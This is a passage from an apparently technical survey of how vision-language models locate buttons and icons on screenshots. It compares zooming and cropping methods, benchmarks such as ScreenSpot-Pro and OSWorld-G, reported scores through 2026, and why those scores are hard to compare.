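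The software then cuts out 960 by 540 pixels around that first click and enlarges the crop to 1344 by 756. The icon becomes 28 pixels wide, the width of one token. The same half-token error now moves the click by only 10 pixels on the real screen, just to the icon's edge.

The first click can miss the icon's centre by up to 470 pixels horizontally and 260 vertically, and the crop will still contain the whole icon. The software then converts the second answer from a position in the crop to a position on the full screen, as in the earlier Save button example.

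Zooming in helps most when shrinking the screenshot has removed detail that a crop can restore. GPT-6.1-Sol receives screenshots at full resolution, and in the GUI-Lens tests described earlier it did no better with crops than without them.

### Cropping and asking again

Li, Meng and colleagues tried three simple methods with OS-Atlas-7B. The two iterative methods ran for three rounds.

| Method | What the model receives next | Accuracy |
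|---|---|---|
| One look | Nothing more | 18.9% |
| Iterative Zooming | The quarter of the screen that contains its click | 31.0% |
| Iterative Narrowing | A crop of half the width and height, centred on its click | 31.9% |
| ReGround | A single crop of 1024 by 1024 pixels, centred on its click | 40.2% |

Iterative Zooming crops the screen along fixed lines, so it can split a target near the middle. Iterative Narrowing avoids this by centring each crop on the click, which may explain why it performs slightly better.

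ReGround is the simplest method and did best, probably because of its crop size. Halving the width and height of a 3840 by 2160 screen twice leaves a 960 by 540 crop, and halving them again leaves 480 by 270. When Li, Meng and colleagues varied ReGround's crop, OS-Atlas-7B scored 25.1% with 512-pixel squares, 34.2% with 768, 40.2% with 1024 and 40.1% with 1280. A tight crop enlarges the target but can cut off the panel title or neighbouring buttons that identify it.

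Repeated zooming works better with a limit on how small the crop can get. ZoomClick, introduced in *Zoom in, Click out* (Jiang, Xie et al., 2025), halves the view around each new click but stops at a minimum size. Halving twice scored 63.9%, while cropping straight to a quarter of the width and height scored 62.1%. With the extra look, the model can correct its first click before the view gets narrow.

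The best minimum crop size depends on the model. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 65.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro with no minimum and 72.1% with a 768-pixel minimum. UI-Venus-7B, a model trained specifically for grounding, peaked at 65.7% with a 384-pixel minimum and fell to 62.9% at 896 pixels. Jiang and colleagues suggest that general models rely more on surrounding context, while grounding models do best with tightly focused views.

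With the best settings for each model, ZoomClick raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 54.0% to 72.1%, UI-Venus-7B's from 50.3% to 65.7% and UI-Venus-72B's from 61.4% to 73.1%. UI-Venus-7B with zoom scored higher than UI-Venus-72B without it.

### ScreenSeekeR: a planner proposes, a grounder votes

ReGround fails when the first click is far from the target. In one *ScreenSpot-Pro* example, the instruction was "delete file or folder". OS-Atlas-7B first clicked far from the correct button, so ReGround cropped the wrong area and chose the File tab of a code editor in the background.

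ScreenSeekeR, which Li, Meng and colleagues built to avoid this, uses GPT-4o to decide where to look:

1. GPT-4o receives the instruction and the screenshot. It names areas that probably contain the target and elements that are probably near it. A "new" button, for instance, is often next to a "delete" button.
2. OS-Atlas-7B, the grounder, finds each of these on the screenshot and returns a box.
3. The program expands small boxes into larger candidate areas, and every box votes on every candidate.
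4. It adds up the votes, drops candidates that overlap heavily with a higher-scoring one, and crops the best one.
5. The search repeats inside the crop. Once the crop is small enough (1280 pixels), OS-Atlas-7B locates the target and GPT-4o checks the answer. If GPT-4o rejects it, the search moves to the next candidate.

A box whose centre is at (*x*, *y*) gives a candidate area with corners (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂) this score:

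*s* = exp(−[(*x′* − 0.5)² + (*y′* − 0.5)²] / (2*σ*²)) if the centre is inside the area, and 0 otherwise

Here *x′* = (*x* − *x*₁) / (*x*₂ − *x*₁), *y′* = (*y* − *y*₁) / (*y*₂ − *y*₁) and *σ* = 0.3. A vote at the center of the area has a weight of 1.00, one at the middle of an edge 0.25, and one in a corner 0.06.

The formula stops large areas from ranking first just because they contain more boxes. Suppose a toolbar contains two boxes, both at *x′* = 0.6 and *y′* = 0.5. Each counts 0.95, for a total of 1.89. A whole window contains three boxes, all at *x′* = 0.1 and *y′* = 0.5, and each counts 0.41, for a total of 1.23. ScreenSeekeR therefore searches the toolbar first, whereas a simple count would choose the window.

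ScreenSeekeR raised OS-Atlas-7B's accuracy from 18.9% to 48.1%, an increase of 29.2 percentage points, or about 154%. The paper reports a 254% relative improvement, but that is the ratio of the two scores. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 64.1% on text targets and from 4.0% to 22.4% on icons. GPT-4o, which guides the search, scored only 0.8% when clicking directly, so a model that can't locate a button precisely can still identify roughly where it is.

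ReGround alone accounts for 21 of those 29 points, using two runs of one small model and no planner. ScreenSeekeR's other parts add less. Keeping only GPT-4o's first decision, without the recursive search, gave 41.9%. Leaving out the neighbouring elements gave 46.4%, and replacing the scoring formula with a majority vote gave 46.8%.

### GUI-Spotlight: training a model to search

*GUI-Spotlight* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to choose its own crops with three tools. One returns a quarter of the image, such as the top left, and another cuts out a rectangle between two given corners. The third finds the spot that best matches a given colour and crops around it. The model specifies which image to crop in each call, so it can return to the full screenshot after a bad crop.

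Training had three stages:

- **Imitation:** the model learned from 2,561 recorded dialogues in which the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the tools.
- **Reinforcement learning on web data:** it practised on 12,000 examples from UGround's dataset. The reward covered the final click, the quality of each crop and the format of the tool calls.
- **Reinforcement learning on large screenshots:** it practised on 4,000 high-resolution web pages.

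With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model began to write malformed tool calls after about 300 steps, and its accuracy dropped. Lei and colleagues prevented this with an extra loss that trains the model to repeat its own correct, well-formed answers.

The method raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 38.7% to 52.8%. Lei and colleagues stress that this took only 18,500 samples, compared with millions for some competitors, but UI-TARS-1.5-7B had already been trained extensively on interfaces. The same method raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, from 26.8% to 38.7%. Lei and colleagues also discarded every example whose target covered less than 1% of the image, so the model trained on much larger targets than the benchmark's.

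Without training in search, UI-TARS-1.5-7B could barely use the tools over several turns. Repeatedly cropping around its own clicks worked better, but not as well as the trained search. ZoomClick, which requires no training, improved UI-Venus-7B by 15 points, about the same as GUI-Spotlight's 14-point gain. The starting models differ, but these results show no clear advantage for a learned search over a well-chosen fixed one.

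### Asking again without cropping

A crop removes the rest of the screen, which the model may need to tell similar elements apart. In *Chain-of-Ground*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore keep the full screenshot. They draw a large red circle at the model's first answer, give the marked image to a model and ask for the location again. In a further round, they mark the new answer with a blue square.

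Qwen3-VL-32B scored 67.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro with three rounds, up from 61.4% with one. Using a different model in each round (UI-TARS-1.5-7B, then Qwen3-VL-235B, then Qwen3-VL-32B) raised the score to 68.4%. Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that different models make up for each other's blind spots, although the gain was only 0.9 points. In a two-round test, drawing the mark on the image scored 65.8%, against 64.3% for giving its coordinates in words.

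Marks can correct a wrong choice but can't restore detail the model never received. ZoomClick raised the same Qwen3-VL-32B to 72.1%, even though Jiang and colleagues measured a lower starting score for it. Marks may be more useful where images are already large enough. On 420 photographs of industrial control panels, a second pass raised Qwen3-VL-32B from 81.2% to 87.9%.

Region consistency, introduced by Du, Yan and colleagues (2025) in *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency*, also uses the full screenshot. The method samples 64 answers for each instruction. Each predicted box adds one vote to every pixel it covers, and the final answer is the largest region with the most votes. If a model predicts points, the method first expands each one into a 50-pixel square.

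Voting raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 19.8% to 24.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro, but UGround gained only 0.1 points, and InternVL3-8B fell from 13.3% to 12.5%.

Du and colleagues then used the votes as a reward for reinforcement learning, which requires no correct answers. If *v* is the number of votes at each pixel and *v*_max is the highest count anywhere on the screen, the reward for a box *r* is

*R* = (sum of *v* over the pixels in *r*) / (area of *r* × *v*_max)

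Suppose three of four sampled boxes are identical and the fourth is elsewhere. The three identical boxes each get a reward of 3 / 3 = 1, and the fourth gets 1 / 3. Training makes the majority answer more likely whether or not it is correct, so the method needs a model that already gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong one.

Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the screenshots and instructions of ScreenSpot-V2, without its answers. The model's accuracy on that benchmark rose from 80.1% to 85.1%. Its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro also rose, from 20.2% to 24.7%, which is better evidence of a general gain because the model hadn't trained on those screens.

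### Zooming only when it is likely to help

AdaZoom-GUI, the small model from Pei and colleagues that uses rewritten instructions, predicts a box along with each click. It zooms only if the box is small. With predicted width *w* and height *h*, the condition is

(*w* < *α* and *h* < *β*) or (*h* < *α* and *w* < *β*), with *α* < *β*

Suppose *α* is 40 pixels and *β* is 100. A 20 by 20 icon and an 80 by 32 button both trigger a zoom, but a text field 400 pixels wide and 30 high does not. If the model wrongly chooses a large element, the method does not zoom in to check that choice.

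Zooming in raised one model's ScreenSpot-Pro score from 61.6% to 70.6%. On ScreenSpot-V2, where most targets are larger, the model scored 94.3% without zooming, 91.6% when it zoomed on every item, and 94.5% when it zoomed only on small boxes.

A model's uncertainty can also decide when to zoom. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UI-Zoomer*, sample eight boxes and add two numbers: the average overlap between pairs of boxes, and the average probability the model gave to the text it wrote. If the sum is above a threshold, the method picks the box that most of the others agree with. Otherwise it crops once, and the size of the crop depends on how far the boxes are spread out:

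*σ*² = variance of the box centres + average of (box size / 4)²

The program calculates the spread of the box centres, *σ*, separately for the horizontal and vertical directions, after dropping the two boxes furthest from the middle. For UI-Venus-7B, the crop is a square that extends 2.5*σ* from its centre in each direction and is at least 512 pixels wide. If *σ* is 200 pixels horizontally and less vertically, the crop is about 1,000 pixels wide.

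Adapting the crop size mattered little, since an adaptive crop scored 61.8%, compared with 61.4% for a fixed crop of 0.3 times the screen. Tang, Chen and colleagues tuned the threshold and the size factor separately for each model and benchmark, so results might be worse in a new application.

Yao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AutoFocus*, instead mark the first click on the screenshot and ask the model whether it is right. If the model rejects the click, AutoFocus samples several more answers and measures the uncertainty in each coordinate by its perplexity:

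perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*(token))

AutoFocus uses perplexity to measure how uncertain a model is about each coordinate of a click. Perplexity is 1 when the model is completely certain, and 1.77 if it gives the three digits of a horizontal position probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. AutoFocus makes its search region wider when the horizontal position is uncertain and taller when the vertical position is uncertain. It then runs the model on several regions, marks each resulting click on a copy of the full screenshot and has the model choose among them.

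Results for UI-Venus-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro show how these methods compare with zooming every time:

| Method | When it zooms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One look | Never | about 50% |
| UI-Zoomer | When the sampled answers are uncertain | 61.8% |
| ZoomClick | Always | 65.7% |
| AutoFocus | When the model rejects its own click | 67.8% |

ZoomClick beat UI-Zoomer on this benchmark, probably because nearly every target is small enough for zooming to help and ZoomClick zooms more than once. Zooming selectively helps mainly on easier screens.

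### When zooming lowers accuracy

Each extra look takes time. ZoomClick runs the model five times before its first crop, once on the full screen and once on each quarter. If a click from one of the quarters is close to the full-screen click, the search starts there. In a test by Tang, Chen and colleagues on ScreenSpot-V2, DiMo-GUI, which searches separately for text and icons with repeated crops, took 6 hours and 43 minutes. The same model without crops took 36 minutes.

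Each additional crop also adds a chance of losing the target. If each crop keeps the target 90% of the time, three crops in a row keep it only 73% of the time. Iterative Zooming can't recover from a crop that excludes the target, because every later crop lies inside it. ScreenSeekeR and AutoFocus reduce this risk by trying several areas, but they need more model runs.

Several papers report cases where accuracy fell:

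| Model and method | Test | One look | With zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMo-GUI, every item | ScreenSpot-V2 | 81.8% | 77.2% |
| AdaZoom-GUI, every item | ScreenSpot-V2 | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| MAI-UI-8B, fixed zoom | ScreenSpot-Pro, text in development software | 83.8% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with UI-Zoomer | ScreenSpot-Pro, text in scientific software | 51.4% | 47.2% |
| AdaZoom-GUI, small boxes only | ScreenSpot-Pro, text in operating systems | 83.2% | 80.4% |

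The two ScreenSpot-V2 losses are the strongest evidence that zooming can hurt, because they cover a full benchmark of over 1,200 items. Pei and colleagues suggest that enlarging an already low-resolution image only loses information. The other three rows cover between 107 and 154 items each, so their losses amount to about eight, six and three clicks. All three models still gained overall on ScreenSpot-Pro.

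Even on large screens, a model can zoom too far. Jiang and colleagues grouped ScreenSpot-Pro items by how UI-Venus-72B behaved over four steps. One group contains targets that the 72B model missed at first, found after zooming, and lost again as the view narrowed. On this group, UI-Venus-7B scored 18.9% at the first step, 35.1% at the second and third, and 29.7% at the fourth. The percentages fit a group of 37 items, so the final drop would be two clicks.

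Zooming also doesn't resolve ambiguous instructions. UI-Zoomer's failures often involve several similar icons close together, where it's still unclear in the enlarged view which one the instruction means. Rewriting the instruction, as described in the previous section, helps. Adding rewriting to zooming raised AdaZoom-GUI's score from 70.6% to 76.8%, so the gains from the two methods are nearly additive.

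## How accurate are the models on the main benchmarks?

The best models now hit about 95% of their targets on ordinary screens. On the standard test of professional software, the best score rose from 18.9% in early 2025 to over 90% in 2026. Tests with less familiar programs or more demanding instructions remain harder. Papers often report scores several points apart for the same model on the same test, so a small gap between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

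### ScreenSpot-V2

ScreenSpot-V2 corrects some wrong labels in ScreenSpot, the 2024 benchmark of phone, desktop and web screens. According to *GUI-Libra* (2026), a paper on training GUI agents, the corrected version has 1,269 tasks, and most of its screenshots are smaller than 2560 by 1440 pixels. Scores rose only slightly on the corrected version, from 53.4% to 55.1% for SeeClick and from 75.1% to 76.7% for ShowUI, or about 20 more correct items each. Small differences in how the testers ran the models could account for part of the increases.

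The test no longer separates good models. Xie and colleagues considered it saturated at around 90% in 2025. Since then, GTA1-32B and GroundGUI have reached 95.2%, and POINTS-GUI-G has reached 95.7%, missing about 55 of the 1,269 items. On a test of this size, chance can move a score near 95% by about 1.2 points in either direction, so these three models are effectively tied.

A high score on ScreenSpot-V2 doesn't guarantee accuracy on the harder screens in ScreenSpot-Pro. *V2P* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learns to focus on the centre of the target. The model scored 92.3% on ScreenSpot-V2 and 50.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

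### ScreenSpot-Pro

Li, Meng and colleagues built ScreenSpot-Pro partly because many ScreenSpot images show only a cropped part of the screen, which makes the targets look large. The average ScreenSpot target covers 2.01% of its image, equivalent to a square 204 pixels wide on a full 1920 by 1080 screen. The 80 by 32 pixel Save button from the earlier sections covers 0.12% of that screen. Some of the difference comes from ScreenSpot's phone screenshots, which have fewer and larger controls.

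To collect the items, the group recruited people with at least five years' experience of each program and asked them to do their normal work. When they pressed a shortcut key, a tool took a screenshot and displayed it over the screen. They drew a box around the next target and wrote an instruction for it while they still remembered the purpose of the click. At least two annotators reviewed each item and rewrote instructions that could refer to more than one element.

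The benchmark has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot:

| Category | Programs | Text targets | Icon targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | VS Code, PyCharm, Android Studio, Quartus, VMware | 154 | 145 |
| Creative work | Photoshop, Premiere, Illustrator, Blender, FruitLoops Studio, Unreal Engine, DaVinci Resolve | 198 | 143 |
| Computer-aided design (CAD) and engineering | AutoCAD, SolidWorks, Inventor, Vivado | 197 | 64 |
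| Science and statistics | MATLAB, Origin, Stata, EViews | 144 | 110 |
| Office | Word, PowerPoint, Excel | 177 | 53 |
| Operating systems | Windows, macOS, Linux | 107 | 89 |

The benchmark covers 23 applications and three operating systems, which some descriptions count together as 26 programs. Over a quarter of the items come from office software and operating systems, which are common in most models' training data. A target counts as an icon only if it has no text label, so a toolbar button with both a picture and a word counts as a text target.

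Accuracy varies widely between software categories, which the average score doesn't show. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-32B hit 67.4% of the office targets but only 32.6% of the CAD and engineering targets. UI-TARS-72B, which was trained specifically to operate interfaces, hit 54.8% and 17.2%, respectively.

The models also do poorly on icons, as they do on ScreenSpot. Li, Meng and colleagues point out that professional programs have too many functions to label each one in words and are designed for users who already know the icons.

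ScreenSpot-Pro tests only whether a model can find an element. Li, Meng and colleagues left out tests of planning and task execution because sharing a test environment with licensed software could cause legal problems.

### OSWorld-G

Xie and colleagues built the 564 samples in OSWorld-G from screenshots of agents working in OSWorld. The screenshots are 720 or 1080 pixels high, like the screen of an ordinary computer. Annotators who knew the software well drew the boxes and checked doubtful cases in the software itself.

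The samples need different abilities, and many need more than one:

- **Text matching (268 samples):** finding an element by the words on it, such as "As Attachment".
- **Element recognition (337):** finding an icon or image, often from its function.
- **Layout understanding (252):** choosing between similar elements in different parts of the screen, such as the close button of the top notification bar.
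- **Fine-grained manipulation (154):** hitting a very small area, such as the gap between two letters where the text cursor should go.
- **Refusal (54):** recognising that the requested element is not on the screen.

Fine-grained manipulation is the hardest kind of clicking. ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL, which had the best overall score in the paper (62.9%), got 73.9% on text matching but 47.0% on fine-grained manipulation.

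Most models score zero on the refusal samples because they always click something. These samples make up 9.6% of the benchmark, so a model that never refuses can't score above 90.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused far more often than the others and got 38.9% of the refusal samples right, but its overall score was only 45.2%.

Each OSWorld-G sample also has a second instruction that requires almost no knowledge of software. For example, "Open the filter function for search settings" becomes an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the "search settings" bar. With the second set of instructions, accuracy rose from 46.5% to 59% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, from 54.1% to 63.8% for JEDI-7B, and from 57.1% to 63.7% for UI-TARS-72B. JEDI-7B thus matched UI-TARS-72B with a tenth of the parameters. Xie and colleagues conclude that small models can already locate elements well enough, and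 that the larger model's advantage comes mostly from knowledge of what the controls do. A published OSWorld-G score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which instructions it used.

### UI-Vision, MMBench-GUI and VenusBench-GD

UI-Vision covers 83 desktop applications. Tang, Chen and colleagues list three kinds of task in it: locating elements, locating areas of the layout, and predicting actions. Papers on grounding usually report results for the element task, which has basic, functional and spatial instructions. Spatial instructions describe the target by its position relative to other elements, and every model Xie and colleagues tested did worst on them. UI-TARS-72B scored 31.4% on basic instructions, 30.5% on functional ones and 14.7% on spatial ones.

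*MMBench GUI* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests agents at several levels, with level 2 covering finding elements. According to *Zoom to Essence* (2026), a paper on zooming without extra training, the benchmark's screens come from Android, iOS, Windows, macOS, Linux and the web. VenusBench-GD, from the developers of UI-Venus, also covers several platforms. It has instructions in Chinese and English and separates basic grounding from advanced tasks that require reasoning or a refusal.

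The next table shows how much the same models' scores vary across these tests. The ReLaViS figures come from the comparison of output forms in an earlier section. The figures for MAI-UI, a model family from Alibaba, are its headline results, which probably include zooming.

| Model | ScreenSpot-V2 | MMBench-GUI level 2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.8% | – | 27.6% | 31.4% | 0.9% |
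| UI-TARS-72B | 90.3% | – | 38.1% | 57.1% | 25.5% |
| JEDI-7B | 91.7% | – | 39.5% | 54.1% | 24.8% |
| ReLaViS (7B) | 90.7% | 81.1% | 56.3% | 62.5% (reworded instructions) | 49.7% |
| MAI-UI | – | 91.3% | 73.5% | 70.9% | 49.2% |

The first four models score almost the same on ScreenSpot-V2, although their scores on ScreenSpot-Pro differ by up to 29 points. Scores on MMBench-GUI level 2 are also close to saturation. OSWorld-G and UI-Vision still leave plenty of room for improvement, at least for the models with published scores.

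Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score of 0.9% on UI-Vision is almost certainly due to a fault in the test set-up. In the same comparison, SeeClick scored 5.4% and ShowUI 5.9%, although both are far behind Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on desktop screenshots and had it write coordinates as text, it scored about 33% on UI-Vision. The training helped, but a mismatch in coordinate scales would explain a score near zero more easily than a lack of training would.

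### ScreenSpot-Pro scores from 2025 to 2026

Most developers now report scores on ScreenSpot-Pro, so it gives the longest record of progress. In 2025, the gains came largely from open models trained for interfaces. Tongyi-MAI's *MAI-UI*, the project page for Alibaba's model family, lists several of these models. Small models then caught up. *One Forward Beats Two* (2026) describes InnerZoom, a 4-billion-parameter model that passes details of the target region from its middle layers to the answer, so it needs only one forward pass. It scored higher than some much larger models. *MHVF* (2026), a paper on searching a screen without extra training, collects other published results and the set-up for each.

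The main sources for the commercial models are the developers' own reports. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, and OpenAI published its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, in September.

| Date | Model | Setting | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | CogAgent-18B | One look | 7.7% | Li, Meng and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | ShowUI-2B | One look | 7.7% | Li, Meng and colleagues |
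| Early 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B | One look | 18.9% | Li, Meng and colleagues |
| 2025 | UI-TARS-72B | One look | 38.1% | Xie and colleagues |
| August 2025 | V2P-7B | One look | 50.5% | *V2P* |
| 2025 | UI-Venus-72B | One look | 61.9% | Tongyi-MAI |
| 2025 | GTA1-32B | One look | 63.6% | Tongyi-MAI |
| By March 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B | One look | 65.6% | Pei and colleagues |
| By March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Not given | 72.7% | Pei and colleagues |
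| June 2026 | InnerZoom-4B | One look | 66.2% | *One Forward Beats Two* |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | No tools, maximum effort | 79.3% | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | With tools, maximum effort | 93.0% | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | No tools, maximum effort | 87.3% | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | With tools, maximum effort | 90.7% | Anthropic |
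| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No tools, best result at any effort | 76.9% | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | No tools, best result at any effort | 92.7% | OpenAI |
| By October 2026 | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | With zoom | 80.1% | *MHVF* |
| By October 2026 | KV-Ground-8B | Not given | 80.9% | *MHVF* |
| By October 2026 | GPT-5.5 with GUI-Lens | Repeated cropping | 87.9% | *MHVF* |

With one look at each screenshot, GPT-6 Astra missed about 115 of the 1,581 targets, and GPT-5.6 Sol missed about 365. At the start of 2025, the best model missed nearly 1,300.

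OpenAI's table also lists 87.3% for Claude Fable 5. According to a footnote, the score comes from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, and it matches the one Anthropic measured for Mythos 5. The two versions have the same weights, and Anthropic describes their results as broadly comparable wherever Fable's safety filters aren't triggered. But the filters can affect image tests. Fable 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on a set of biology figures because its filters flagged them.

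Developers seem to be moving on from ScreenSpot-Pro. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has no section on it, and neither does the September card for Claude Fable 5.1. Both instead report results on a newer version of OSWorld, in which the model has to complete whole tasks. No ScreenSpot-Pro scores seem to be public for the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The official *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* was last updated in September 2025, so it doesn't cover models released since.

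### Why the scores can't simply be ranked

Claude Mythos Preview has the highest score in the table, 93.0%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but only Mythos Preview could use Python and an image cropping tool. Without tools, it scored 79.3%, well below GPT-6 Astra.

Tools can reverse the ranking of two models from the same company. Mythos 5 scored 8 points higher than the older Mythos Preview without tools but 2.3 points lower with them, because tools added 13.7 points to Mythos Preview's score and only 3.4 to Mythos 5's.

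Image size probably explains much of that difference. Mythos Preview has Anthropic's older limit of 1,568 visual tokens per image, and Mythos 5 has the newer limit of 4,784. A 3840 by 2160 screenshot is therefore shrunk to about 2576 by 1449 pixels for Mythos 5 and about 1456 by 819 for Mythos Preview. A 20-pixel icon becomes 13.4 pixels wide for Mythos 5 and 7.6 for Mythos Preview, so cropping restores more lost detail for the older model. Image size doesn't explain why Mythos 5 ended up behind, and Anthropic gives no reason.

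Image size affects open models in the same way. Microsoft researchers trained six models of different sizes and found that the number of image tokens had a large effect on ScreenSpot-Pro and UI-Vision scores. They also note that many papers report only the number of parameters, so readers cannot tell how much image detail a model received.

Papers use three main settings. In the Set-of-Mark setting, the score also depends on the detector that numbers the elements, and the drawn boxes can hide small controls unless the tester also supplies the clean screenshot. In the direct setting, the model gives a location after one look at the whole screen. In the interactive setting, it can crop or zoom before it answers. A model's score can vary widely between settings. OS-Atlas-7B scored 18.9% directly, but *MHVF* lists results from 31.0% to 49.7% for systems that combine the same model with some form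 of repeated search.

Prompts also affect scores, even for the strongest models. Anthropic's earlier prompts for ScreenSpot-Pro gave the image's dimensions including padding (blank pixels added along the bottom and right edges). While testing Mythos 5, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes became confused when the same image appeared in its file system at a different size. The company changed the prompt to give the dimensions without padding and reran its older models, so scores from its previous system cards are not strictly comparable with the new ones.

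A tester who compares many models has to decide how to prompt each one and how to read its answers. *MedSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of medical software, uses different prompts for specialised and commercial models and converts every answer to one coordinate scale. Any answer its scoring code can't read counts as no prediction. This is reasonable, but a mistake in converting one model's answers would lower only that model's score, and the coordinate format alone can change a score by 30 points or more.

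The rule for a correct click can also differ. *MedSPOT* allows GUI-Actor, which points at image patches, a tolerance of 14 pixels, but requires every other model to click inside the box. If the tolerance extends the box on all sides, the 80 by 32 pixel Save button becomes 108 by 60 pixels, about two and a half times the area.

OpenAI also reports each model's highest score at any level of reasoning effort, while Anthropic averages five runs at maximum effort. Taking the best of several settings favours OpenAI's models because the highest score may be partly luck, but on 1,581 items the advantage is probably under a point and can't explain the 5.4-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5. The official leaderboard uses greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token, so it gives the same answer each time.

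*GUI-Libra* counts 1,555 ScreenSpot-Pro tasks, 26 fewer than the original paper. Leaving out 26 tasks can change a score by at most 1.7 points, and usually by much less. The method of averaging also has a small effect. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scores 47.6% on the leaderboard, which weights every task equally, and would score 48.2% if its six category scores were averaged.

Together, these choices can give the same model very different scores. Without zooming, different papers report ScreenSpot-Pro scores of 19.8%, 26.8%, 27.6% and 28.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 54.0% and 61.4% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Xie and colleagues limited images to roughly the size of a 1920 by 1080 screen, and a different limit could easily change a score by several points. Their paper also reports two OSWorld-G scores for OpenAI's Operator, 40.6% in a table and 51.8% in a chart.

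Developers rarely publish every setting, so anyone who reruns a model may have to find by trial and error which coordinate scale, image size, prompt and reasoning mode produced the official score. The safest comparisons are between models that one group ran the same way, such as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, or GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

### Are ScreenSpot-Pro's screens realistic?

Xie and colleagues argue that ScreenSpot-Pro makes the task artificially hard through "extreme resolutions that rarely occur in typical computing environments". The screenshots partly support this. Li, Meng and colleagues preferred screens larger than 1920 by 1080 when collecting them, and *GUI-Libra* reports that the largest are 5120 by 2880.

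They also switched off monitor scaling, which enlarges everything on a high-resolution screen so that people can read it. With scaling at 200%, a 3840 by 2160 screen draws a 24-pixel icon 48 pixels wide. Without scaling, it stays 24 pixels wide and covers a quarter of the area, which many people would find uncomfortably small. Where an expert used two monitors, the screenshot covers both, which halves the share of the image that each target takes up.

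However, ScreenSpot-Pro's targets are a normal size relative to a full desktop screen. The average target covers 0.07% of the image, which on a 1920 by 1080 screen would be a square about 38 pixels wide, the size of an ordinary toolbar button. The average ScreenSpot target would be 204 pixels wide, so by this measure ScreenSpot-Pro is closer to normal desktop use. ScreenSpot-Pro's screenshots have an unusually large number of pixels, which forces many models to shrink them before processing.

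The more relevant benchmark depends on where the agent runs. A company that runs agents on virtual machines can choose the screen size, and Anthropic uses 1920 by 1080 for its OSWorld tests. OSWorld-G is the better guide there. An agent on someone's own computer has to work with the existing screen, and an engineer with two large monitors may well have a screen like those in ScreenSpot-Pro.

### Wrong labels and test items in the training data

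A correct click usually counts as a miss when the label is wrong, so a model that has never seen the answers should miss nearly all the wrongly labelled items. Its error rate is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of wrong labels. GPT-6 Astra missed 7.3% of ScreenSpot-Pro, which suggests that at most about 7% of the labels are wrong. The true share is probably lower, because some of those misses must be real mistakes. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 4% for ScreenSpot-V2. As scores rise, wrong labels and ambiguous instructions account for more of the remaining errors, and further gains become harder to interpret.

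That argument fails if a model trained on the test items, because it could have learned the wrong labels too. ScreenSpot-Pro's screenshots and answers have been public since early 2025, and outsiders can't check whether closed models trained on them.

Training on a benchmark's screenshots without the answers may give a model little extra advantage on that benchmark. Du and colleagues trained a small model this way on ScreenSpot-V2. Its accuracy rose almost as much on ScreenSpot-Pro, which was not used in training. Training on the answers as well would presumably help much more.

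Training data can also overlap with a benchmark less directly, as when JEDI trained on OSWorld screens. If this had helped JEDI much, its lead over similar models should be unusually large on OSWorld-G. JEDI-7B beat UI-TARS-7B by 6.6 points there, compared with 3.8 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 7.2 on UI-Vision, so the overlap seems to have mattered little.

ReLaViS trails MAI-UI by 17 points on ScreenSpot-Pro but scores half a point higher on UI-Vision. Many of the programs in UI-Vision also appear in ReLaViS's training data. Training on the same programs is useful if an agent will work with them, but the UI-Vision score overstates how well the model would do on software it has never seen.

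## What makes the models miss outside the standard tests?

A standard benchmark pairs each screenshot with one instruction and scores one click, so the cause of a miss is rarely clear. It could be the instruction's wording, the target's size or position, or a window in front of the target. In 2026, several groups published tests that change one of these conditions and keep the rest the same. Others test actions that require more than a single correct click.

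### Different wording and a different zoom

*GUI-Perturbed* tests three models that share the same 7-billion-parameter base, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 390 steps from Mind2Web's saved web pages. It renders each page in four ways: unchanged, with restyled and reordered buttons, at 70% browser zoom, and with smaller text. Each step has a direct instruction, such as "Click on 'Submit' button", and a relational one, such as "Click on the button above 'Email'".

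| Model | Direct | Relational | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% | 83.6% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% | 84.9% | 29.6% |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% | 89.2% | 57.8% |

UI-TARS-1.5 scored 56 points lower with the relational wording, although both instructions refer to the same element on the same page. It also did worse on the relational instructions than Qwen2.5-VL, despite its extra training on interfaces. GTA1, which adds reinforcement learning to UI-TARS-1.5, did much better.

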